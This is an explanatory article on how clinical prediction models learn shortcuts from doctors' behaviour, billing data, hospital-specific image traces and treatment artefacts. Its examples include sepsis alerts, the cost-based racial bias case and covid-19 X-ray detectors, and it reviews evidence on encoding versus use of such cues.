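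It is also hard to tell which estimate is right. Ordinary validation compares predictions with what happened, but nobody can observe what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment. In a 2021 review, Lin and colleagues found 13 papers up to the end of 2019 with methods for predicting risk under a hypothetical treatment, and described the techniques for validating such models as still at an early stage. Xu and colleagues tested their heart-risk model by adjusting the survival times of patients who took statins, using the same assumed drug effect they had built into the model. Sperrin and colleagues object that this makes the test partly circular, because an error in the assumed effect would affect both the predictions and the adjusted outcomes. They suggest testing on data from a time or place in which the treatment was rare, although those patients may differ from today's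 in other ways.

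## When records reflect clinicians' behaviour and costs instead of illness

Treatment changed the outcomes in the pneumonia records, which made asthma look protective. Clinicians also decide what goes into a record. A test result exists because someone ordered the test, out of worry or routine, and a charge exists because someone delivered a service. A model trained on such records can predict well by tracking what doctors and hospitals did, even if it has learned little about disease.

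### What a missing value means

In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients have a recorded heart rate of 0. Caruana and colleagues explain that a 0 stood for any value that staff had not measured or had assumed to be normal. They found no recorded heart rate between 40 and 120, so the hospitals had apparently entered 0 for everyone in that range. Most patients also had a 0 for blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear. The model lowered the predicted risk of death for these patients, probably because doctors hadn't ordered the test for people who looked well.

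Statisticians call this informative missingness. Let R be 1 if staff measured a value and 0 if they did not, and let Y be 1 if the patient died. Missingness is informative when

P(Y=1 | R=0) ≠ P(Y=1 | R=1),

so that the gap in the record helps to predict the outcome. Such gaps are common because sicker patients generate more data. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients in class 4 of the anaesthetists' fitness scale, who have life-threatening disease, had laboratory results on five times as many days as the healthy patients in class 1. A researcher who keeps only patients with plenty of data will therefore end up with an unusually sick sample.

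The timing of measurements can also mislead. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a daily rhythm in the blood sugar of critically ill patients, which researchers first attributed to the body clock. Later work traced at least part of the rhythm to staff taking more samples from sicker patients.

Replacing missing test results with estimates does not necessarily remove information about which tests doctors ordered. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a model that estimates any missing values among 39 laboratory measurements before making its prediction. Some information about doctors' test orders remained, and the developers ran separate analyses to measure how much it contributed.

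An invented example shows how this signal can be useful and how it can fail. A hospital has 1,000 patients, and its doctors order a lactate test for the 200 who look worst. Of those 200, 60 die, compared with 16 of the other 800. A model whose only input is whether somebody ordered the test has an AUC of 0.82. The hospital then starts testing everyone on arrival. The patients are no different, but the model now gives all of them a 30% risk of death when the true average is still 7.6%, and its AUC drops to 0.5.

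### Test orders as predictors of survival

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how much information test orders carry. They checked whether the records of two large Boston hospitals showed each of the 669,452 eligible patients seen in one year as alive three years after that year ended. For each of 272 laboratory tests, they first looked only at whether a patient had had the test. After adjustment for age, sex and race, having had the test was associated with survival for 233 tests (86%). Tested patients were more likely to die for 211 of these tests and less likely to die for the other 22, which included cholesterol and prostate tests that doctors tend to order at routine check-ups.

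The time of the order also mattered. Among patients whose white blood cell count was taken at 4 am and came back normal, 85.4% survived. At 4 pm, 93.0% of patients with an abnormally low count survived, as did 91.4% of those with an abnormally high one. Doctors seldom draw blood in the middle of the night unless they are worried about the patient. Repeat tests showed a similar pattern. Patients with a normal count less than a day after their previous test did worse than patients with an abnormal count a year or more after theirs.

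Agniel and colleagues then compared two kinds of model for predicting survival from each test. Both included age, sex and race. One added the test result, and the other added the hour, the weekday and the time since the previous test. For 174 of the 210 tests with enough repeat measurements, adding the result or the timing improved prediction over age, sex and race alone. Timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of those 174 tests (68%). The interval between tests was the best single predictor for 76 of the 210 tests, and the result was the best for 56.

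These models were deliberately simple, each built around one test, and a model with a patient's full history might depend much less on timing. Some of the effect could be biological, since certain laboratory values vary over the day. Whether the patient was an inpatient or an outpatient also explained some, but only part, of the association with the hour. Still, the study shows that a developer who puts raw records into an algorithm is giving it information about what doctors suspected as well as the laboratory values.

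### Predicting from the bill

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, went further and used no laboratory values. They used billing data on 42.9 million admissions to 973 US hospitals between 2013 and 2018. The data list what the hospital did, such as two troponin tests (which look for heart damage), a chest X-ray and an aspirin tablet, but contain no test results, vital signs or notes. The researchers gave a neural network each patient's charges for the first calendar day, demographic details and circumstances of admission. The comparison figures come from a model that other researchers had built on the full records of two hospitals.

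| Outcome | AUC from first-day charges | AUC from full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay (about a week or more) | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The charges model was at a disadvantage because a patient who arrived at 11.30 pm contributed only half an hour of charges. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that models with similar AUCs may be relying on clinicians' behaviour, and that a model should exceed these figures before anyone uses it to guide decisions about individual patients.

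The results support the warning by showing that data on clinicians' actions are enough to give a model a good AUC. They are weaker evidence about any particular model, because a full-record model with the same AUC might use other information. The gap in AUC between the full-record model and the charges model is also wider than it looks. For death in hospital, the full-record model ranks 5 in 100 pairs of patients the wrong way round, and the charges model 11. Physiology, or something else in the full records, seems to add a good deal to the prediction of death, although the two models were tested on different patients.

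Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues give an example of how such a model could confuse a doctor. She suspects a dangerous condition and orders a test, which comes back normal, so she rules the condition out. A model that relies on the order still shows a high risk. If she takes the score seriously, she may order more tests to find out what is wrong, and those orders become further input for the model.

### Sepsis alerts that follow the doctor

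A sepsis alert is meant to identify cases that doctors have not already noticed, so an alert that depends on the doctors' own actions does not serve that purpose. It can still do well in an evaluation. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 have sepsis. Doctors recognise 80 of these cases and start antibiotics, and they also give antibiotics as a precaution to 90 of the other 900 patients. An alert that fires whenever a nurse records an antibiotic catches 80% of the sepsis cases, 47% of its alarms are correct, and its AUC is 0.85. Yet every alarm is for a patient already on treatment, and the alert misses the same 20 cases that the doctors missed. If the evaluation counts only the scores from before the first antibiotic, every patient has the same score and the AUC is 0.5.

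The usual way of dating sepsis allows this. Under the definition that Wong and colleagues applied, organ function can worsen up to 24 hours after the first sign that doctors suspected an infection. If an alert fires after the doctors have acted but before the official onset of sepsis, the evaluation counts it as an early warning.

Andrew Wong also led an earlier evaluation of the first Epic model, *External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model in hospitalized patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021). According to Dutta and colleagues' summary, the AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model detected a third of sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. *Evaluation of sepsis prediction models before onset of treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) then examined how much of this performance came from the period after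 doctors had acted. Dutta and colleagues report that the AUC was 0.62 at baseline and 0.47 when the evaluation counted only predictions from before treatment began. The model therefore ranked patients no better than chance at the stage when a warning could have changed what doctors did.

Another study found an AUC of 0.83 for the first model, but the study identified sepsis by billing codes. Results probably vary so widely because researchers defined and timed sepsis differently and because hospitals differ. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* also covers Epic's models for deterioration, readmission, end-of-life care and missed appointments. It found lower and more variable AUCs in outside studies than Epic had reported.

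### Where the revised model stands

Three evaluations from 2026 test version 2 on large numbers of patients. The table sets them beside the earlier results.

| Evaluation | Version | Scores counted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) | 1 | Whole stay, before sepsis | 0.63 |
| Kamran and colleagues (2024) | 1 | Before treatment | 0.47 |
| Wong and colleagues | 2, fine-tuned | Before sepsis | 0.82–0.92 |
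| Wong and colleagues | 2, fine-tuned | Before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order | 0.80–0.90 |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2, locally trained | Before sepsis | 0.89 |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2, locally trained | Before the first lactate order | 0.75 |
| *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation* | 2, not fine-tuned | Highest score for each stay | 0.86 |
| *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation* | 2, not fine-tuned | Scores through the stay, for sepsis in the next 8 hours | 0.62 |

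The fourth row is the best evidence that version 2 does more than reflect what doctors already suspect. Wong and colleagues moved the cut-off back to the earliest sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, and the AUC fell by no more than 0.03 at any of the four sites. In the cases the model caught, it reached the threshold a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that sign, depending on the site. It also beat version 1 at every site. Version 1's AUCs on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

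Version 2 still depends on what clinicians have already done. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, because they are too erratic. Wong and colleagues' published AUCs therefore exclude patients who became septic in that hour without a blood count. The model could not provide a usable warning for these patients, who made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan.

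The Massachusetts results are harder to interpret. Dutta and colleagues conclude that version 2 did not lose significant accuracy before doctors recognised sepsis. Their antibiotic and blood culture results fit that conclusion, but the fall in AUC to 0.75 in the lactate analysis does not. The first two analyses could hardly have found a fall under the Sepsis-3 label, because the researchers dated sepsis from the first culture or antibiotic and had therefore already excluded most later scores. Lactate orders play no part in that label. But the alarms' precision, averaged over all thresholds, rose from 0.24 to 0.38 in the lactate analysis. This suggests that sepsis was more common among the remaining patients, so AUC may have fallen partly because the model had to tell sick patients apart from one another.

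The same problem appears when the analysis groups patients by what doctors had already decided. Of the Massachusetts encounters, 68% were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Few of these patients had sepsis, and giving them low scores is fairly easy. Among patients whom doctors admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. Much of the overall AUC therefore comes from separating patients who needed admission from those who did not, which doctors were already doing.

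*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint from June 2026, tests version 2 without fine-tuning on 31,951 hospital stays in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston. The usual method takes one score per stay. The Tufts team used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis, and the highest score in the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alarms for every true one. But a doctor on the ward doesn't know in advance when sepsis will begin, so can't pick out those eight hours. When the team instead checked at each hour of a stay whether the score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the average AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alarms for every true one.

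Many hospitals silence repeat alarms to avoid overloading their staff. When the Tufts team simulated an eight-hour silence after each alarm, the AUC dropped to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later true ones. Wong and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues also scored individual predictions and got AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four or eight hours. Their models were adapted to local patients and their methods of averaging differed, so it isn't clear how much of the gap is due to the lack of fine-tuning in the Tufts test.

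Version 2 is better than version 1 and probably gives some warning before doctors act, but most of its alarms are false. In Massachusetts, at most half of the flagged patients had sepsis at any threshold. None of the three evaluations measured whether the alerts helped patients. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests a benefit from an Epic sepsis model. It compared patients before and after the alert was introduced and found 44% lower odds of death in hospital afterwards. However, it identified patients by billing codes, so the odds may have fallen only because the hospital began to record milder cases.

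### When the label records what doctors did

Clinicians' behaviour also affects the label, where it is harder to notice. Because the Sepsis-3 label depends on a culture and antibiotics, a patient whose sepsis the doctors overlooked counts as not having it. An alert for that patient counts as a false alarm, and a low score counts as correct. An alert can also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that the label requires, which can make the alert count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They found that sepsis rates at their sites did not change after version 2 was introduced, which makes the second problem less likely to have had much effect. The Massachusetts and Tufts studies avoided the second problem by hiding the scores from clinicians.

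Cost is the best-known faulty label in medicine. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial model that American health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra help, such as more nursing support and easier access to appointments. The programme was meant for people with the greatest health needs, but the developer had trained the model to predict the cost of each patient's care in the coming year, on the reasonable assumption that care for sick people costs more.

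Sicker patients generally cost more, but cost also depends on how much care people get. If two patients each need $10,000 worth of care, and one receives 90% of it and the other 70%, a perfect model of spending will predict $9,000 and $7,000 and rank the second patient lower. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, for reasons that probably included poorer access to care. As a result, among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic referral to the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that, if equally ill patients had had equal chances of selection, the share of Black patients in the automatically referred group would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

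Inspecting the model's inputs would not have exposed the fault. They excluded race and consisted of age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, prescriptions, and past visits and costs, all of which a doctor might accept as evidence of need. The model's weights were suited to predicting cost, and it predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients, so the standard check of outputs against labels revealed no problem either. Obermeyer and colleagues found the disparity only when they compared the scores with outside data on the patients' illnesses and on measurements such as blood pressure and long-term blood sugar.

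They then trained new models on the same inputs with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring group when the label was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Together with the developer, they also tried a label that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. A count of chronic conditions also has a weakness, because a condition enters the record only after a doctor has diagnosed it. People with poor access to care may go undiagnosed as well as untreated, and a model trained on that label would still underestimate their need.

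### When clinicians' behaviour is a fair input

Agniel and colleagues object to treating the traces of clinicians' behaviour as noise. A doctor's decision to order a blood test at 4 am reflects her experience, intuition and examination of the patient, which records seldom capture in any other form. Discarding the order loses information that may be more accurate than the test result. They recommend modelling the care process explicitly, and suggest that insurers could use such models to forecast life expectancy or costs. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues, despite their warnings, suggest that administrators could use their charges model to gauge how ill the current inpatients are and plan staff and beds. For scheduling nurses, it doesn't matter whether the forecast comes from lactate levels or lactate orders. The cost model would likewise have been sound for setting a budget.

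Forecasts of this kind still depend on ordering habits, so somebody has to check them whenever those habits change, as they did at the hospital that began testing everyone. But the manager does not use the forecast to decide whether a particular patient needs a lactate test.

The emergency physician with the score of 40 is in a different position. If her own orders have raised the score, it reflects her own suspicion, though it looks like a second opinion. If a colleague on the previous shift placed the orders, the score could alert her to a concern she may not have heard about, but it is useful only if she knows that it reflects a colleague's concern. Otherwise she may mistake one doctor's hunch for independent evidence and treat the patient more confidently than the facts justify.

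The number of tests in a record is the least reliable signal of health for patients who have had too little attention. A model that has learned to associate few tests with good health will assign a low risk score to someone whose doctors dismissed his symptoms or who could not afford to come in earlier. If the hospital then uses the score to decide who gets a closer look, these patients are the least likely to get one, and the next set of training data will again contain few tests for people like them.

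## Shortcuts in medical images

A chest X-ray shows the patient's lungs, but it also contains traces of how the hospital took it. Manufacturers process their images differently, radiographers place their own markers in the frame, and patients too ill to stand are X-rayed in bed. If a disease is more common at one hospital, or among patients in bed, these traces help to predict it. Developers usually train convolutional neural networks on such images. These networks pass the pixels through many layers of filters, and developers don't mark which part of the image is the lung.

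### The three-hospital pneumonia study

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) made this problem widely known with *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained neural networks to find pneumonia in 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) research hospital, Mount Sinai in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

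| Hospital system | X-rays | With pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 112,120 | 1,353 (1.2%) |
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 14,515 (34.2%) |
| Indiana | 3,807 | 39 (1.0%) |

The rates differ partly because the sites had different kinds of patients. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines used for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labels also differed. A program extracted them from radiologists' reports at NIH and Mount Sinai, and at Mount Sinai it counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

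Zech and colleagues trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, then tested each on images from patients it had not seen. They kept the Indiana images for external validation.

| Training data | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on both pooled | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
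| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The jointly trained network scored 0.931 on the pooled images, much higher than on the images of either hospital alone. That would be odd if its predictions depended only on signs of pneumonia.

A rule that ignores the lungs altogether does nearly as well. Suppose it ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. A random pneumonia image from the pooled data comes from Mount Sinai with probability a = 14,515/15,868 = 0.915. A random image without pneumonia comes from NIH with probability b = 110,767/138,648 = 0.799. The rule puts the two in the right order if both of these things happen, which has probability ab. If the two images come from the same hospital they tie, and the AUC counts a tie as half. Therefore

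AUC = ab + ½[a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b] = (a + b)/2 = (0.915 + 0.799)/2 ≈ 0.857.

Zech and colleagues tried such a rule on their test images and got 0.861. The formula (a + b)/2 works for any yes-or-no cue, where a is the share of patients with the disease who have the cue and b is the share of patients without the disease who lack it.

The same arithmetic accounts for almost all of the AUC of 0.931. About a quarter of the pairs consist of two images from one hospital. If the network ordered those pairs as well as its separate results at Mount Sinai and NIH imply, and ranked the Mount Sinai image above the NIH image in every remaining pair, its AUC would be 0.929. The extra performance from ranking images by hospital would not help any doctor. A doctor at Mount Sinai has to tell Mount Sinai patients apart, and among them the network's AUC was 0.805.

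The match doesn't prove that the network worked this way. The network trained only at Mount Sinai could not have learned that pneumonia was rarer at NIH, yet it reached 0.862 on the pooled images. Some of the separation between hospitals may therefore come from real differences in how ill the patients were, or from signs in the image that a portable machine was used.

### Changing only the prevalence

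To test whether the difference in prevalence was responsible, Zech and colleagues built five artificial cohorts. Each had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH, and 5% of the patients in each cohort had pneumonia. The cohorts differed only in how those cases were divided between the hospitals. The values in the column for hospital alone come from the formula above.

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Network's AUC on both | Network's AUC in Indiana |
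|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.68 |

When pneumonia was equally common at each training hospital, the network did equally well at those hospitals and in Indiana. As the difference in pneumonia rates grew in either direction, its AUC at the training hospitals rose above its AUC in Indiana. This is much better evidence of a shortcut than the original comparison, because the kinds of patients and images stayed the same.

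The results from Indiana are less certain because there were only 39 pneumonia cases there. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 0.73 for the most unbalanced cohort in the top row and from 0.65 to 0.82 for the balanced one. These intervals overlap, so the study establishes that imbalance inflated the internal figure but not that it made the network worse elsewhere. In the original comparison, the jointly trained network had the highest AUC of the three in Indiana, though those intervals overlap as well. A hospital relying on the 0.931 would still have greatly overestimated the network's performance.

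Here the hospital is the confounder, and the look of its images is the possible shortcut.

Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify which hospital an image came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai, over 99.9% in each case. Radiographers put a small metal token in the corner of the frame to mark the patient's left or right side, and each hospital had its own style of token. Covering the tokens would not have been enough to hide the hospital. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average 36 of them were each sufficient to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

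A model trained only on one hospital's patients can still learn shortcuts. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. The team then inspected the images and found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, one of which stored its images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). Even perfect knowledge of the department would have helped little in predicting pneumonia, however, because so few of the images came from the emergency department. Ranking patients by department gives an AUC of only 0.51, where 0.5 is chance.

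### Covid-19 detectors

Two years later, many research groups trained networks to detect covid-19 in chest X-rays and reported very high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that the usual training data were nearly the worst possible for this task. The images with covid-19 came from one collection and those without it from another, so anything that distinguished the collections also distinguished the labels. By the formula above, the source alone would give an AUC of 1.

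DeGrave and colleagues reproduced the set-up with 408 covid-19 images, which volunteers had gathered from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 older images from NIH. The network did well on new images from the same sources but lost half its predictive performance on images from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. They then trained a network on the Spanish data, where both kinds of image came from one region and one research team had published them. That network also did well on its own sources and poorly on the others.

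The team considered other reasons for the drop. Simpler networks did no better. The drop also remained when the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of covid-19, a check made in case the Spanish patients had positive laboratory tests but no visible lung disease.

The team altered images to see which features the networks were using. They swapped the left-right markers between an image of a patient with covid-19 and an image of a patient without it. The swap multiplied the predicted odds of covid-19 in the negative image by about a million, enough to raise a predicted probability of 1 in 100,000 to 91%. In the positive image, it divided the odds by nearly 280. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. Moving the shoulders of a patient without covid-19 to the top corners of the frame, where they tended to be in the positive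 images, multiplied the odds by about 700. The networks had also learned something about the lungs, but DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their performance.

Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested a harder task, telling covid-19 from other kinds of pneumonia. With covid-19 images from Germany and pneumonia images from NIH, the AUC was 1.00 on new images from those sources and 0.38 on images from other sources. A result so far below chance suggests that the network relied on some feature that accompanied covid-19 in the training data and ordinary pneumonia in the images from other sources. When both kinds of image came from Valencia, the AUC was 0.96 on new images from Valencia and 0.63 on images from elsewhere. Some earlier groups had made the task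 easier by taking their pneumonia images from children aged one to five and their covid-19 images from adults, so a network could succeed by judging chest size.

Ben Ahmed and colleagues had already cropped their images to the lungs, so cropping is not always enough to prevent shortcuts. A network can even succeed using the background alone. *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* (Antony, Kakileti and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which Sadre and colleagues trained some covid-19 networks on the lungs alone and others on images with the lungs removed. Both groups of networks had similarly high accuracy.

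These early detectors are now obsolete, and their designs lost most of their apparent accuracy when retrained on better data. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues retrained ten published designs on 20,515 X-rays from 25 British hospital centres, where patients with and without covid-19 attended the same hospitals (*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, 2024). Many of the original publications had reported AUCs above 0.90. After retraining, the ten had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.78 in Leeds, which supplied no training data, and from 0.59 to 0.71 in Granada.

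Shortcuts remained possible in the British data. X-rays usually pass through the patient from back to front, but staff reverse the direction if the patient is too ill to stand in the normal position. In the training data, 83% of the covid-19 images were taken this way, compared with 65% of the others. The best network raised more false alarms on reversed images, as one would expect if it had learned the association. Direction alone is a weak cue, however, with an AUC of 0.59. All the images from Granada were taken in the normal direction, so the cue was of no use there. This may explain a little of the lower performance in Granada, but the labels also differed. Granada required a positive test within 24 hours of the X-ray, while the British label allowed one from 14 days before to 28 days after.

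Part of the difficulty was medical, because Covid-19 can look very much like other kinds of pneumonia. The best network had an AUC of 0.78 in Leeds, and 0.88 in a subset from which Harkness and colleagues had excluded patients with those diseases. Cropping the images to the lungs did not help here either, and it made this network more likely to misclassify patients with other pneumonias.

### What a drop at a new hospital proves

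A lower AUC at a new hospital does not prove that a model relied on a shortcut. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024) show this in *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*. They trained a covid-19 network on 300 images, half of them positive, from one Spanish hospital and one model of X-ray machine. Neither the hospital nor the machine model varied, so the network could not use either as a shortcut. They then tested the network elsewhere.

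| Test images | Fall in AUC |
|---|---|
| Second hospital, same model of machine | 0.10 |
| Second hospital, machine with different image processing | 0.19 |
| Second hospital, machine that also converts X-rays to brightness differently | 0.34 |

With the last machine, the network was no better than chance. Its filters had apparently adapted to the original machine's pixel values, so they responded differently to signs of disease in images from another machine. Each test set had only 94 images, so the figures are uncertain, but the drops in performance were statistically significant. The consequence for patients may be the same as with a shortcut, but the remedy is different. Training on images from more machines should help with unfamiliar pixel values, but it can introduce a shortcut if one machine is used for sicker patients.

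A network can perform well at a new hospital and still rely on a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam about as well at outside hospitals as at the original ones. If more men than women have covid-19 at both sets of hospitals, a network that uses sex will keep some of its accuracy without detecting any sign of the disease.

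### Drains, skin markings and rulers

Chest drains are a clear example of a shortcut that carries over between datasets. In a pneumothorax, air collects between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung can collapse. Doctors treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), a study of a model pretrained on paired medical images and text, describes the drain as a typical shortcut for pneumothorax. The tube is easier to see than the thin line at the edge of a partly collapsed lung.

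Suppose 100 of 1,000 archived X-rays show a pneumothorax, and 80 of those patients already have a drain. Of the other 900 patients, 45 have a drain for some other reason, such as fluid. A model that detects only drains has an AUC of (0.80 + 0.95)/2 = 0.875. External validation may well confirm this figure, because other hospitals also drain these patients' chests. But patients arrive in the emergency department without a drain, so the model gives them all the same low score and its AUC there is 0.5.

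Zech and colleagues warned in 2018 that a model can generalise well across hospitals and still have little clinical use if it relies on a treatment that is common everywhere. As with the asthmatics in the pneumonia records, the problem comes from past treatment, but here the treatment is visible in the image. A radiologist can see the drain but can't tell from the score whether the drain produced it.

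Surgeons often draw on the skin around a mole they intend to remove, so the markings reflect a doctor's suspicion. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* cites an experiment in which a network that distinguished melanomas from benign moles rated several benign moles as more suspicious when there were markings next to them. Its specificity, the share of benign moles it correctly classified as benign, fell significantly. The melanoma study kept pictures with markings. Its investigators thought the problem was less serious there because all the lesions were melanomas that needed removal, but they conceded that surgeons might outline the thicker and more suspicious-looking ones more often.

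A ruler in the picture could have the same effect if dermatologists tend to measure the moles that worry them. In both cases the model's output would reflect a colleague's judgement, as a sepsis alert does when it depends on the doctors' own test orders.

### Cues that no reader can see

People can remove rulers and markers from images because they know to look for them, but some other cues are invisible to experts. Gichoya and colleagues showed in 2022 that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays with high accuracy. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, note that the result held for several types of medical image, although experts could not perceive the signal. Networks can also predict a patient's sex and race from brain scans, which clinicians generally can't do reliably.

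Race is easier to recover from some types of medical image than from others, so each type has to be checked separately. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) examined networks for fetal ultrasound scans. A network trained to recognise which part of the body a scan showed contained hardly any information about the mother's ethnicity (AUC 0.59). A network trained to predict ethnicity alongside its other tasks did no better than guessing (AUC 0.42).

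Pathology slides are a particularly clear example of images that carry an invisible trace of where they were made. Laboratories cut tissue into thin slices and stain them, and small differences in procedure leave a pattern across the whole slide. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (January 2025) tested ten large networks pretrained on slides for general use, and reports that their output identified the hospital more accurately than the type of cancer. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark for prostate cancer, the hospital could be identified from the output of nine of those ten networks with 93–99% accuracy.

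### Encoding a cue and using it

Three claims about a cue in a medical image require separate evidence: that the image contains the cue, that a diagnostic model encodes it (meaning that it can be recovered from the numbers the model computes), and that the model's prediction depends on it. Researchers often move from the first claim to the third, concluding that a diagnosis depends on the hospital because a network can identify the hospital from the image.

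Zech and colleagues' hospital detector shows only that the cue is present in the images, because it was a separate network with a different task. To test whether the diagnostic model encodes the cue, researchers freeze its inner layers, which turn an image x into a list of numbers z = f(x), called an embedding. The model's last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to produce a score, w·z. The researchers train a new set of weights v so that v·z predicts the scanner or the hospital. If this works, the embedding contains the cue.

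A model may encode a marker in its embedding without using it in the prediction. For example, an embedding might have just two numbers, z₁ for cloudiness in the lung and z₂ for the style of the corner marker. If the disease score is 2z₁, the marker is encoded but has no effect on the score. If the score is 2z₁ + z₂, changing the marker changes the score. DeGrave and colleagues' marker swap is evidence that the model used the marker, because the prediction changed while the patient's lungs stayed the same.

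The ultrasound networks in *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* encoded information that they showed little sign of using. The network for recognising body parts was correct for about 96% of scans. New weights trained on its frozen embeddings identified the scanner with an AUC of 0.91 and the hospital with an AUC of 0.77. But the weights it used for body parts pointed in almost entirely different directions from the weights for the scanner. The researchers then removed images so that most scans of each body part came from a single scanner, and retrained the network on the rest. This brought the two sets of weights into closer alignment. The network's accuracy stayed about the same, so an ordinary evaluation would not have revealed the change.

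This is reassuring for the original network, but the scanner could still affect the disease score indirectly. In the example with two numbers, a scanner that makes every image paler could raise z₁, which would change the disease score even though the weight on z₂ was zero. Comparing weights shows whether the last layer directly uses a scanner signal, but may not reveal that the scanner has distorted the features that look medical.

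Whether a model uses an encoded cue seems to depend heavily on how useful the cue was in training. Achara and colleagues compared the image regions that mattered to models predicting disease, either fluid around the lungs or Alzheimer's, with those that mattered to models predicting sex. By their measure, the disease models relied more on sex when sex and disease were more strongly associated in the training data. The results from Zech and colleagues' five cohorts follow the same pattern.

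### Large pretrained models

The pneumonia network of 2018 was small by current standards, with about 7 million parameters, and the team shrank each X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels before training. Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network that others have pretrained on many images, and train only a small classifier on its embeddings. Pretraining on a large and varied set of images could, in principle, reduce a model's reliance on differences between scanners.

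Recent evidence on encoding is fairly consistent and runs against that hope. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) tested embeddings of chest X-rays from a large public collection. A simple linear classifier identified the scanner's manufacturer (out of 15) with 85.7% accuracy and the institution (out of 37) with 46.6%. Accuracy for the institution was lower than in the three-hospital study, but random guessing among 37 institutions would be right less than 3% of the time. These results don't show whether a diagnosis based on the embeddings would depend on the manufacturer.

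In pathology, there is some evidence that hospital signatures in a model's embeddings lead to classification errors. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* compares how strongly biological features and hospital signatures organise those embeddings. Only one of the ten models scored above 1, the point at which biology outweighs the hospital, and only slightly. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that the classification errors in that study were traceable to the hospital signature. If a slide without cancer resembles cancer slides from the same laboratory more than it resembles healthy tissue from elsewhere, a classifier that relies on resemblance will misclassify it.

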